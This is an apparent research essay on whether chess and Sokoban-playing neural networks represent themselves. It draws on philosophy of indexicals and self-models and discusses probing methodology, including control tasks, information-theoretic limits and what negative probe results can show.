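The nearest evidence on pauses is a largely unsuccessful probe for loops that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024. It tested whether the network represents a loop already in progress, not whether it predicts one. Box routes can't help, because the agent touches no box during a loop. Labels for the agent's own future steps could, since they include the squares it visits in a loop. A probe's score on those squares alone would show whether the network represents its loops in advance or chooses each step as it goes.

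## Is representing one's own future actions a form of self-representation?

A network that stores its own later moves and acts on them might still not represent itself, because a thought can represent a future action without representing who will perform it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how much human thinking works this way, and their arguments also apply to game-playing networks.

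An imaginary chess solver can serve as the test case. It receives the knight puzzle just after Black's pawn has captured on g6, and it outputs "rook to h4 next". In one setup, a newspaper prints this output under a diagram. In another, the solver is playing the game, and a robot arm makes the move. The solver runs the same calculation in both.

### Does a plan include the planner?

The simplest argument that the solver represents itself starts from what makes a plan succeed. In the game with the arm, "rook to h4 next" succeeds only if this solver moves this rook. A rook move in somebody else's game wouldn't fulfill the plan, so the solver seems to be part of what the output means.

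Even if a plan succeeds only when the system that made it carries it out, the plan may not represent that system. A recipe with the step "add the eggs next" succeeds only if whoever is cooking adds the eggs, but it doesn't mention a cook. Similarly, when a solver's output controls an arm, the output concerns the solver because of that connection. If someone unplugs the arm, the solver will no longer make the move, but nothing inside the program has changed. So if self-representation is something inside a system, a system doesn't represent itself merely by carrying out a plan.

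One can reply that a state's meaning depends partly on what it connects to, so plugging in the arm does change the meaning. This view is reasonable, but it counts too many things as self-representation. A thermostat's "on" signal would then represent the thermostat's own next action, and researchers would learn almost nothing about a network by finding self-representation in it.

### Predicting one's own movements

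Theories of motor control provide a better argument, because they describe a component that models the system's own body. *The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) compares several ways a brain could control a fast movement. It could fix the whole movement in advance and correct it only at the end, or it could keep comparing the arm's position with the goal, which means waiting for signals from the arm. In Grush's scheme, the brain sends each command to the muscles and a copy to an emulator, a circuit that responds to commands much as the body does. The emulator's prediction can arrive before the body's signals.

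Grush combines the two sources with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings. In a stripped-down form:

prediction = previous estimate + effect of the command

new estimate = prediction + k × (sensor reading − prediction)

Suppose the brain estimates that the elbow is at 40° and sends a command that should add 10°, so it predicts 50°. If the sensors read 54° and k is 0.25, the new estimate is 51°. The more reliable the sensors are compared with the prediction, the larger k should be. With k = 1, the brain uses only the sensors, and with k = 0, it relies on its commands alone.

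The brain can also run the emulator on commands it never sends to the muscles, which lets it estimate the outcomes of different actions and compare plans. This is close to what the Sokoban agent does when its kernels extend a box's route before any box has moved.

The two systems model different things, though. Limbs grow and muscles weaken, so a useful emulator has to keep adjusting to its particular body. A rook can go from d4 to h4 whoever is playing, and a box moves one square whoever pushes it, so a network can learn these rules without learning anything about itself. Grush describes the brain's emulators as models of "the body and environment", but look-ahead in a board game needs only a model of the environment. The solver would have something like a body model if it predicted, for instance, that its robot arm tends to put pieces down slightly too far to the left.

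### A robot that learns to limp

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger treats the motor emulator as part of a self-model. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (2008), he argues that the experience of being a self exists, but that no selves exist as things in the world. The experience arises when a system has "a consistent internal model of itself as a whole". Some people who have lost an arm feel that they can still move it at will. Metzinger suggests that their brains still monitor the commands to the arm and, because no signal from the missing arm contradicts them, build the movement into the self-model.

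Metzinger doesn't think a self-model requires life or consciousness. His example is the starfish, a four-legged robot that Bongard and colleagues built in 2006. It starts with a random movement and records its sensor readings. It then generates 15 candidate models of its own body that might explain them, and chooses the next movement for which their predictions differ most. It uses the new readings to improve the models. Once the models converge, the robot uses the best one to work out a way of walking. When it loses part of a leg, its readings no longer match the model's predictions, so it builds new models and learns to limp.

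Unlike the solver, the starfish robot has a model that describes itself. That model can be wrong about the robot, and changing it changes how the robot walks. The solver's "Rook to h4 next" describes a chess move, and it would be just as accurate if the arm were replaced with a different one.

Metzinger (2006), in *Reply to Gallagher*, gives three conditions for "second-order embodiment" that researchers could check in a machine: describing the system as representational helps explain its intelligence, the system has one explicit and coherent model of itself as an agent with a body, and its use of that model helps explain its behaviour. The solver meets only the first condition. The Sokoban agent comes closer to the second, because it marks the square where its figure stands and its kernels reflect the rule that the figure must stand behind a box to push it. However, this information is spread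 over many channels, and nobody has shown that it forms a single model.

Metzinger also discusses a brain kept alive in a vat, which resembles the solver with its arm unplugged. He says the brain's self-model would no longer meet the third condition, because it would not help explain intelligent behaviour. But he hesitates, since the model would still have the function it acquired during evolution. So even a theory with a low bar for self-models makes them depend partly on use.

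A system can model something that happens to be itself without modelling it *as* itself. The philosophical case against self-representation in plans depends on this distinction, and the starfish example doesn't settle which kind of modelling is involved.

### The shopper with the torn sack

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to warn the shopper whose sack was leaking. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Eventually he realised he was the shopper, and stopped and straightened the sack in his cart.

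Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Perry stopped because he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with any description of Perry removes the explanation. The belief that John Perry is making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. Perry calls a word that cannot be replaced in this way an essential indexical. An indexical is a word like "I", "here" or "now" whose reference depends on who uses it, and where or when.

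Perry adds a version with mirrors. If he had mistaken his own reflection for another shopper, he could have pointed at it and correctly said "he is making a mess". This belief would have been about Perry, but it would have made him push his cart faster.

Perry's example doesn't show that a network must represent itself to act on its stored moves, because the solver with the arm does so without an "I". Perry needed the "I" because he could think of himself in two ways, as "the messy shopper" and as "me", and only the second led him to act. The solver represents the rook move in only one way, and that representation controls the arm directly.

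This would change in a third setup, where the solver receives the positions of all ten games at a tournament, including its own. It might work out that White should play a rook to h4 on board six but not make the move, because it hasn't registered that it is White on board six. Like Perry with the sugar, it would need some internal equivalent of "that's me" before it could act.

Some philosophers doubt that indexicals are essential even for people. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), Ruth Millikan grants that agents must take account of how they stand to the things around them, but denies that these relations are generally the kind that indexical words express. To pick up a cup, a person's brain needs the distance between hand and cup, but it isn't obvious that it also needs an "I". Ball argues in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, from a computational theory of mind, that no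 thoughts are indexical, though he acknowledges that few others reject the usual view. Perry maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that there are essential indexicals in the sense he meant in 1979. If Millikan or Ball is right, we can't infer an internal "I" from action in people or machines. Even if Perry is right, we can't infer one in the solver, because it can't mistake itself for anyone else.

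Perry's own solution, which separates the state a believer is in from what the believer believes by being in it, also helps with networks. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, and it leads them all to check their carts, but each of them believes something about a different person. Similarly, two copies of the solver playing the same position in different games are in the same state, but each copy's state concerns its own game because of facts outside the program.

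### Weather without a place

Perry took this further in his 1986 essay "Thought without Representation". He imagines a small group of people in a place called Z-land, who never travel and know of nowhere else. When they see rain, they say "it is raining" and fetch their umbrellas. Whether their statement is true depends on the weather in Z-land, but they have no name for Z-land and don't need to think of it. Perry says their talk *concerns* Z-land without being *about* it.

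The place where it is raining is an unarticulated constituent of a Z-lander's thought, meaning that the truth of the thought depends on the place but nothing in the thought stands for it. Z-landers don't need to represent the place because the rain they see always falls where they will get wet. Someone who telephones a friend in another town does need to tell the two places apart, because rain in the friend's town is no reason to take an umbrella.

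This is the best argument for answering no, and it fits the solver closely. "Rook to h4 next" concerns the solver when the arm is connected, just as "it is raining" concerns Z-land. Nothing in the program has to stand for the solver, because the solver is always the one to move in the positions it receives. The tournament with ten boards corresponds to the telephone call.

The word "next" works in the same way. Perry's 1979 paper describes a professor who believes all day that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*. The solver doesn't need a separate belief about the time, because the position it has just received is always the present one. Both the "I" and the "now" come from how someone connected the solver to the game.

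Leela's network and the Sokoban agent are in the Z-landers' situation. Leela's network receives one position at a time and rates the moves of whichever side is to move, and the Sokoban agent always sees one board with one figure on it. Neither ever had to work out which player it was. Anyone who says that their plans also represent the networks themselves must therefore explain what that extra component would do. Motor control may require such a component in animals, because their bodies change, but games with fixed rules do not.

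### Two gods and a portable map

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, seems to give the opposite answer, because he argues that all belief is about oneself. Philosophers commonly treat a belief as a relation to a proposition, which Lewis understands as a set of possible worlds. On that view, to believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to take the real world to be one where it does.

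Lewis objects by describing two gods who know exactly which world is theirs, and so know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something other than a proposition, since he already knew all the true ones. Lewis concludes that the object of a belief is a property that the believer ascribes to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain. This also covers ordinary beliefs, since someone who believes that the glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does.

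On Lewis's theory, if the solver has beliefs, they are all self-ascriptions. "Rook to h4 next" would ascribe to the solver the property of being about to move a rook to h4, or perhaps only the property of facing a position where that move wins. Lewis discusses a madman, Heimson, who believes he is David Hume and whose head matches Hume's in every way that matters to what he believes. They have the same belief, which is true of Hume and false of Heimson. Two copies of the solver, one with a working arm and one without, are like Hume and Heimson. The copy without a working arm is wrong if the output ascribes the property of being about to move, but both are right if it ascribes only the property of facing a winning move. Identical programs have the same beliefs on Lewis's view, so whether the arm works can't determine which property the output ascribes. That would have to depend on the role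 the state plays in the program.

Yet Lewis's theory doesn't require the solver to contain a representation of itself. Holton (2005), in a handout for a philosophy course at MIT, points out that Lewis puts the self in the attitude, not in its content. Holton's later essay, *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015), stresses that self-ascription in Lewis's sense is a basic relation, which Lewis leaves unanalysed, and doesn't involve picking out a subject and ascribing a property to it, as one would with another person. The theory therefore makes every believer self-locating, so being self-locating is not evidence of a self-model.

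Lewis's account also fits the value output of a chess network well. His example is a man lost in a library who wants to find his way out. If one lost reader gets out in a possible world and another doesn't, the man doesn't like or dislike that world as a whole, but wants to be the reader who gets out. Similarly, a decisive game of chess is worth +1 to one side and −1 to the other. The value output must score the game from one side's perspective, so it has the structure that Lewis assigns to desires about oneself. But it always uses the perspective of the player to move, which alternates each turn, and it would do the same for a game between two strangers.

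Lewis borrows from Perry the case of Rudolf Lingens, a man with amnesia who is lost in a library. He reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library without learning who or where he is. The AI oracle that Byrnes proposed, which would have no concept of "me", would read news reports about itself in the same way. Lewis compares this kind of knowledge to a portable map without a dot for "location of this map". The map is accurate, but the traveller can't use it to find out where he is. A chess network's knowledge of chess is like this map, and the network doesn't need the dot because it is always given the current position.

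### Grades of self-representation

Other philosophers treat self-representation as a matter of degree. In *The Mirror of the World* (2014), Christopher Peacocke distinguishes subjects that represent the world but not themselves, those that represent themselves without having a concept of "I", and those that have the concept. In *The Situated Self* (2007), Jenann Ismael develops the comparison with maps and asks how a system connects its picture of the world to its own place in it.

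Metzinger distinguishes three grades of embodiment. In first-order embodiment, useful behaviour comes from the body's physical build, without explicit computation, as in some walking machines. Second-order embodiment adds an explicit body model that the system uses, and third-order embodiment adds conscious experience of the body. *First-order embodiment, second-order embodiment, third-order embodiment* notes that the grades also classify whole systems, such as a worm and the starfish robot. The grades don't transfer well to a chess network, which has no body to model.

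Recent philosophy of AI agency has focused more on goals and reasons than on self-representation. Patrick Butlin's "Reinforcement learning and artificial agency" (2024) argues that systems that learn from reward can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that also search ahead with a model of their environment can act for reasons in some sense. The Sokoban agent plausibly meets the first standard, and perhaps part of the second because its kernels contain fragments of a model of the game. Neither standard requires a model of the agent itself, so a system could qualify as an agent without representing itself in its plans.

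The arguments suggest a five-step scale for game-playing networks. Each test requires the system to use the information, because a solver that stores its own version number but never consults it represents itself only trivially.

| Step | What the solver would have | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action content with no subject | "rook to h4 next" | researchers can read later moves from the activations, and changing them changes the present move |
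| 2. A frame centred on the player | "my rook to h4 next", where "my" means the side to move | the representation changes when the player changes and the board doesn't, and the system's moves depend on it |
| 3. Self-prediction | "I will push the pawn", although the rook wins | the representation matches the system's own choice where the best move and other players' choices differ from it |
| 4. Its own limits or state | "I overlook long bishop retreats" or "I haven't finished calculating" | changing the system while the board stays the same changes the representation, which then affects behaviour |
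| 5. Itself as a trained network | "I am a program whose training caused that habit" | the system connects outside information about such a program with its own behaviour, and acts on the connection |

The steps needn't come in this order. The starfish reaches a form of the fourth step, since its model changes when its body does, but nothing suggests that it reaches the fifth. Neither the first nor the second requires the solver to represent itself, because a Z-lander could have both. Grush's earlier *Perception, imagery, and the sensorimotor loop* (1998) describes an emulator of the space around an agent, organised from the agent's own standpoint. This frame is richer than a chess network's, but it needn't contain any information about what occupies its centre.

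The third step is the lowest at which whether the representation is right depends on the particular system. If a stronger player replaces the solver, "the rook wins" stays true, but "I will push the pawn" may become false. The third step is therefore a reasonable place to start calling something self-representation. Someone who thinks a plan's meaning depends on how it is used may prefer to start at the first step, where Byrnes's standard for self-awareness also seems to begin.

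### Where the two networks stand

| Step | Leela's network | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reached in many tactical positions | reached |
| 2 | reached, because the designers built it into the input | partly reached |
| 3 | not shown | undecided |
| 4 | no evidence | a suggestive behaviour, but a largely failed probe |
| 5 | no evidence, and no input that could carry the information | the same |

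The forgotten puzzles count against placing Leela at the third step, because the decoded line isn't the one it plays. To move it there, researchers would need puzzles of a kind that the look-ahead studies filtered out, in which the network starts a combination correctly and then reliably goes wrong. If its activations at the start already contained the later mistake, and a stronger network's activations contained the right move, that would be evidence of self-prediction. Researchers would still have to check that the network doesn't simply evaluate the mistake as the best move. The sign of self-prediction would be that the network represents one move as good and another as the one it will play.

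The fourth step would require Leela to register something about its own reliability. For example, its value output might be lower for positions where winning depends on a kind of move the network tends to miss. But Leela learned from the outcomes of games in which a search chose the moves, so training did little to encourage it to track the network's own weaknesses. A version trained on games played without search would be a better candidate for this step.

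The Sokoban agent is harder to classify. At the second step, the agent's path depends on where its figure stands, but the routes for boxes can form on a board without a figure. The figure could be the agent's representation of itself, or just a game piece that moves when the network produces an output. Perry's mirror suggests a test in which researchers put two identical figures on the board, only one of which the network controls, and the network has to work out which. An agent that had trained on such boards and then planned for the right figure would have something like the dot on Lewis's map. The existing agent has not trained on such boards, so its failure on one would mean little.

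The level with two equally good routes doesn't settle the third step, because the stored route causes the behaviour it matches. To show that the agent predicts itself, researchers would have to find a part of the network that represents the coming choice but doesn't influence it. Blocking that part would leave the agent's moves on such levels unchanged, but would disrupt something else that relies on knowing them in advance. A small game network may have no use for such a part, since it can just make the move.

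Pacing is the closest either network comes to the fourth step. It gives the agent time to finish its plan, and whether the plan is finished is a fact about the agent as well as the level. The largely unsuccessful probe for loops looked for a signal that the agent was pacing, which is different from a signal that its plan is unfinished. Experiments can easily separate the state of the plan from the state of the board, because an agent's plan improves while it stands still and the board stays the same. If some activation tracked the plan while the board was unchanged, and raising that activation by hand on an easy level made the agent start to pace, the agent would be using information about its own calculation, which would be a minimal form of the fourth step. Without such an activation, pacing could be explained more simply by weak or conflicting values in the path channels, which fail to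 produce a confident push and leave the agent wandering until they settle.

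## What does it prove when a probe finds no self-model?

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that their Sokoban agent probably doesn't represent being in a loop, because a probe reached an F1 of only 31%. Early users of probes often reasoned this way. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes a 2018 paper that took low accuracy to suggest that information "is not represented in the hidden state". According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the consensus is now that a failed probe is weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear probe couldn't read the fact at the place the researchers chose.

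### How a probe can miss what is there

A probe can miss information if it reads the wrong part of the network. In Leela, probes for the third move's landing square worked best on a late layer. In the ResNet that plays Sokoban, a probe that read all the layers predicted box pushes much better than one that read any single layer. A team that tested only one layer could have underestimated both networks.

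The network may also encode the fact in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose it marks "yes" by giving two activations the same sign and "no" by giving them opposite signs. Then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean yes, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean no. No weighted sum of the activations separates the two answers, but their product does. It is unclear how common such codes are. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are plainly nonlinear, but says that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a nonlinear code for a variable in its computation. The Sokoban agent is also a small recurrent network, but linear probes easily read its box routes.

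Even a powerful probe can miss information that is present if it has too little training data. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in eleven languages. One probe read the activations of BERT, a language model that processes each word in the context of its sentence. Another read a list of numbers for each word that was the same in every sentence. BERT's activations must contain at least as much information as the list, since they also determine which word it is. But in six of the eleven languages, the probe on BERT recovered slightly less information. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the limited training data.

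Tests for a self-model will often have little data, because the relevant events are rare. In the Sokoban test, a probe that always predicts a loop scores an F1 of 12.8%, which implies that only about 7% of the positions were in loops. In Leela, a layer has 49,152 activations for the whole board, so a linear probe on the full layer would have almost six weights for each of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues found.

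Finally, the researchers may have chosen the wrong concept. The best-documented case is Othello-GPT, where a linear probe succeeded only after Nanda and colleagues changed the labels from colours to "mine" and "yours". They compared their probe with the two colour probes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original study of the network. These are the scores at the layer where the new probe did best:

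| Method | Squares labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing the likeliest content for that square and turn | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 74.8% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The linear probe's 74.8% accuracy probably comes almost entirely from the empty squares, which are the same under both sets of labels. A game starts with four discs and adds one per turn, so on average a little under half the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would get about 73%. So the linear probe found almost nothing about disc colour, even though the network tracks the whole board.

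Nobody knows how a game-playing network would represent itself, if it did, so there is a serious possibility that a probe's label will miss the target, as "white" did when the network represented "mine". Belinkov points out that researchers have to define the properties they probe for in advance. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts without human labels, but they acknowledge that they considered only linear directions with few nonzero entries.

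### When the probe learns the task itself

More powerful probes would catch some of these cases, but they are also more likely to work out the answer themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed the language model ELMo for 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they also gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. Because these tags are random, ELMo should not represent them, and a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

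Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one can memorise nearly as well as it can tag, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. A chess version could assign a random yes or no to each of the 64 squares, then label each position with the answer for the square the player's king is on. A probe that did well would only have located the king and memorised 64 answers.

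Control tasks can also reveal learned information that accuracy alone would miss. A probe with 1,000 units was about equally accurate on ELMo's second layer (97.0%) and on a comparable untrained network (97.1%), but its selectivity was 8.8 on the trained layer and 1.6 on the untrained one. On the untrained network, the probe could get its answers by identifying the word, while on ELMo's layer it had to rely more on what ELMo had learned about the sentence.

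Other researchers dispute the use of control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a model's representations can't help a probe predict random labels, and reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags even though other tests in the paper suggested that it was selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to somebody who already has the activations. A probe that needs a complicated rule then gets a worse score, even if it is accurate.

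Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to design control tasks for anything other than single words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has since adapted them to a language model's step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching with a given internal state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position.

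The Sokoban loops need a similar control. Most of them began in the first five steps of a level, so a probe could beat the baseline by detecting that a level has just started. Shuffling the labels among positions from the same step would show how much of the 31% comes from timing.

A probe's failure to find a self-model is more informative if the probe is able to memorise. If it can learn random labels from the same activations and the same amount of data, but still fails on the real labels, it probably didn't fail for lack of capacity. Using a small probe therefore makes a negative result less convincing, although it makes a positive one more convincing.

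### The board already contains the answer

Pimentel and colleagues also raised a more basic objection. If probing measures how much information a network's activations carry about a property, they argued, then the natural quantity is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the property, R the activations, H(T) the uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) the uncertainty that remains after R is known. Processing a signal can remove information about T but never add any. BERT's activations are a function of the sentence, so they can't carry more information about its grammar than the sentence itself. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations carry exactly as much.

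Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, on this measure, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds it in the network. Researchers should always use the strongest probe available, because a weaker one only underestimates the information.

Without search, Leela's network computes its move probabilities from the position alone, using fixed parameters. A large enough probe could therefore predict those probabilities from the raw board, at worst by containing a complete copy of the network. It could also predict them from the network's activations, as long as different positions produce different activations. So if probes can be any size, probing can't show that information about the network's own choices is absent, and finding that information wouldn't prove that the network has a self-model.

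Pimentel and colleagues suggested studying how easily a probe can extract information, without proposing a measure themselves. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied one. They define information relative to a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the formula:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

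The first term is the uncertainty about Y that remains for the best predictor in V without access to X, and the second is the uncertainty that remains with access. If V contains every possible function, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, computation can create usable information. An encrypted text contains the whole message, but a reader who can't break the code gets nothing from it until somebody decrypts it. Similarly, a chess position determines whether Black has a forced mate, but a linear probe may not be able to detect this from the raw board, though it might after several layers of processing.

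A probe can show at most that a certain family of predictors can't use any information about the self, so a claim that a network has no self-model needs that qualification. Experiments that change activations and watch the network's behaviour have the same problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied methods that match a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm, then check whether changing a step has the predicted effect. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they reached a perfect score on language models with random parameters, for the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence.

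With a flexible enough mapping from activations to a self-model, researchers could find one in an untrained chess network. Sutter and colleagues report that the mapping needed for a perfect score became simpler during training, so its complexity may still be informative. But any claim that a self-model is present or absent depends on an assumption about how networks encode information.

### Facts that never vary

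Self-models are also difficult to probe for because many of the facts one would expect in them are the same for every input. Leela's network, for example, has the same number of layers, the same weaknesses and the same training run whatever position it evaluates.

A probe learns by comparing inputs where the answer is yes with inputs where it is no. If researchers labelled 100,000 positions with "this network has 15 layers", every label would be yes. A probe that ignored the activations and always answered yes would be 100% accurate, even on a network with random parameters. A label that never varies also has zero entropy, H(T), so its mutual information with the network's activations, I(T; R), must be 0 whatever the network represents. Neither result shows whether the network represents its number of layers.

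Pooling activations from several networks would make the number of layers vary, but a probe could then predict that number even if no network represented it. If half the activations came from a network with 15 layers and half from one with 10, the probe could easily learn to tell the two networks apart, because separately trained networks arrange their activations differently.

Belinkov describes a related experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, making it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. So if a probe succeeds once researchers vary a property, that doesn't show that the network ever used it.

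Researchers can test whether a network represents some standing facts about itself by probing for their consequences. "I overlook long bishop retreats" is true in every position, but "my preferred move is wrong here" is true in only some, so a probe could look for it. If the probe succeeded, the network might only be registering that the position is complicated. If it failed, that would be evidence against the network using the standing fact in this way, but the network could still represent the fact in another way.

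A constant can also shape a network without being represented anywhere in it. The Sokoban agent's preference for shorter routes, for example, seems to come from the fixed penalty for each step. No probe can test for "each step loses 0.1 points", because the penalty never changed. Explaining the preference required studying the weights.

### What a network without memory can't track

For some facts about a network's circumstances, nobody needs a probe. A network like Leela's keeps nothing from one position to the next. Its activations are a fixed function of its parameters and its current input:

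activations = g(parameters, input)

The parameters don't change after training, so the same position always produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. It makes no difference whether the engine has three minutes left or three seconds, or whether the opponent is a beginner or Stockfish. If Z is such a circumstance, X the input and R the activations, then

I(Z; R) ≤ I(Z; X)

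A network's activations can't carry more information about a concept than its input does. This limit holds for every layer, every encoding and every definition of the concept, and it doesn't rely on a probe, which can miss information that is present. If a network receives only the current board, nothing inside it can track the clock, the opponent or the state of the surrounding search beyond what the position reveals.

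A position gives some clues about facts that aren't on the board. When few pieces remain, the game has probably been long and the player may be short of time. An opponent who is a queen down for nothing is probably weak. A strange position may come from a search, because searches often explore moves that no good player would make. But if an engine examines 800 positions per move, only about one in 800 positions the network evaluates is real. Always guessing "hypothetical" would then be right almost every time without any clue from the board, which is again the problem of facts that hardly vary.

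The normal version of Leela also receives earlier positions, which can reveal more about the opponent than a single board does. The inequality still applies, with X as the whole input. It applies only to the network, because the search program around the network records how often it has visited each move.

The argument doesn't rule out every kind of self-model. Training could build fixed facts about the network into its parameters. A late layer could also represent something about the calculation in progress, for instance that earlier layers favoured a different move. This information depends only on the position and the parameters, so the inequality allows it.

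### Why the Sokoban agent is different

The DRC agent's memory carries over from move to move, so its activations depend on every board it has seen since the memory was last reset. They keep changing even while the agent stands still. The agent could therefore count its steps, detect that it has returned to a square, or track whether its plan is finished. The only things it certainly can't track are those that never affect its inputs, such as how long the researchers pause the program between moves.

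Whether the agent actually tracks any of these things is a question for experiments, and a well-run probe that finds nothing can at least put a number on how little it found. Suppose researchers train a linear probe to tell from the agent's memory whether it has already walked in a loop during the current level. They pick test positions so that the answer is yes in exactly half of them. On 10,000 positions that the probe has not seen before, it is right 50.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error is

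√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005

or half a percentage point. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is

50.4% + 1.96 × 0.5% ≈ 51.4%

So the probe's true accuracy is unlikely to be above about 51.4%. A full answer to a balanced yes-or-no question is worth one bit. If the probe is right with probability p, and equally often for both answers, its guess is worth

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. For p = 0.514, this is about 0.0006 bits per position, or one part in 1,700 of a full answer.

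The condition about equal errors matters. A different probe might output yes for only 140 of the 10,000 positions, always correctly, and no for the rest. It would be right in 5,140 cases, also 51.4%, but its outputs would carry about 0.014 bits each, some 25 times as much. Average accuracy can be close to 50% even when a signal is strong, if the signal is rare, so researchers should also check the positions where the probe is most confident.

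The calculation also assumes 10,000 independent positions. If the test used 50 positions from each of 200 levels, and the answer rarely changed within a level, it would contain little more than 200 independent cases. The upper limit would then rise from 51.4% to about 57%.

Even with perfect sampling, the limit applies only to a linear probe trained on these activations, with these labels and this much data. More test data would give a more precise measure of that probe's accuracy, but it wouldn't correct for probing the wrong layer, assuming the wrong encoding or testing for the wrong concept. The Othello probe for colours, for example, would still have failed if tested on a million boards.

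Researchers can make a broader claim by ruling out these explanations one at a time. If the score stays flat when they double the training data, a shortage of data becomes a less likely explanation. They can also test every layer and use nonlinear probes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did something similar for several small networks. Its probes on shuffled labels scored between 0.498 and 0.502, against a baseline of 0.5. At one layer, a linear probe scored only 0.560 and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525, so the restriction to linear probes didn't explain the low score.

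Chance accuracy may also be the wrong baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews with some success from a BERT with random parameters. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network, and notes that 20 copies are enough for a test at the 5% level. If the probe does no better on the trained agent than on these copies, training hasn't made the fact any easier for that probe to read.

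Belinkov recommends comparing a probe's accuracy with an upper bound, such as the accuracy of a separate model trained only to predict the label from the input. For past loops the upper bound is close to 100%, because the sequence of boards shows whether the agent has returned to a square. If a wide range of probes stayed near 50% on that question, and the same probes could find the information in a network known to contain it, their failure would be fairly good evidence that the agent keeps no usable record of its loops. If even a dedicated model can't predict the label, as with a move that the agent picks partly at random, we can learn almost nothing about the agent from a failed probe.

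## What experiments could show that a game-playing network has no self-model?

A failed probe is weak evidence, so a convincing case against a self-model would combine several tests with different weaknesses. Researchers have already run some of these tests on game-playing networks. The last column of the table lists proposed experiments.

| Test | Run on chess or Sokoban networks | What a test for a self-model would add |
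|---|---|---|
| Labels that vary between positions | probes for the Sokoban agent's own later moves and for its loops | a label for the network's own coming errors |
| Comparison with a twin | a comparison of channels and kernels across five Sokoban agents | predicting one agent's moves from another agent's activations |
| Positive control | only the opposite kind, untrained networks in which a probe should find little | a network that must track its own limits |
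| Erasure | switching off weights, heads and groups of channels | removing only the information about the network itself |
| Complete account | labels for 75 of the Sokoban agent's 96 channels | a measure of how much of its play the account explains |

### What is there to exclude?

A network has a self-model if it internally represents its own dispositions, state, limits or nature and uses that representation in its processing. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two similar conditions for introspection in language models. The first is privileged access, where a model's report about itself depends on internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal. The second is second-order computation, where the model represents something about its own representations. They point out that a model judging the sentiment of a text also reads off its internal states, and nobody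 calls that introspection.

For a negative result, the first condition, privileged access, is easier to test. Both conditions are necessary, so a network without privileged access doesn't introspect in this sense, and researchers can show this without agreeing on what a second-order representation looks like. The classifiers compared in such a test must be limited in size, as probes must.

The label must also differ between positions, which facts such as "this network has 15 layers" do not. Several candidates do, but each has a simpler explanation that a test would have to exclude:

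| Candidate | How to label it | Simpler explanation for a successful probe |
|---|---|---|
| The network will choose a losing move here | compare its move with a strong engine's | the position is complicated |
| It will follow up with a particular inferior move | play on from the position | it rates that move as best |
| Its last layers will overturn the earlier layers' choice | read the policy after each layer | the winning move is a sacrifice |
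| Its plan will change in the next few ticks | let the agent stand still and decode the plan again | the level is large |

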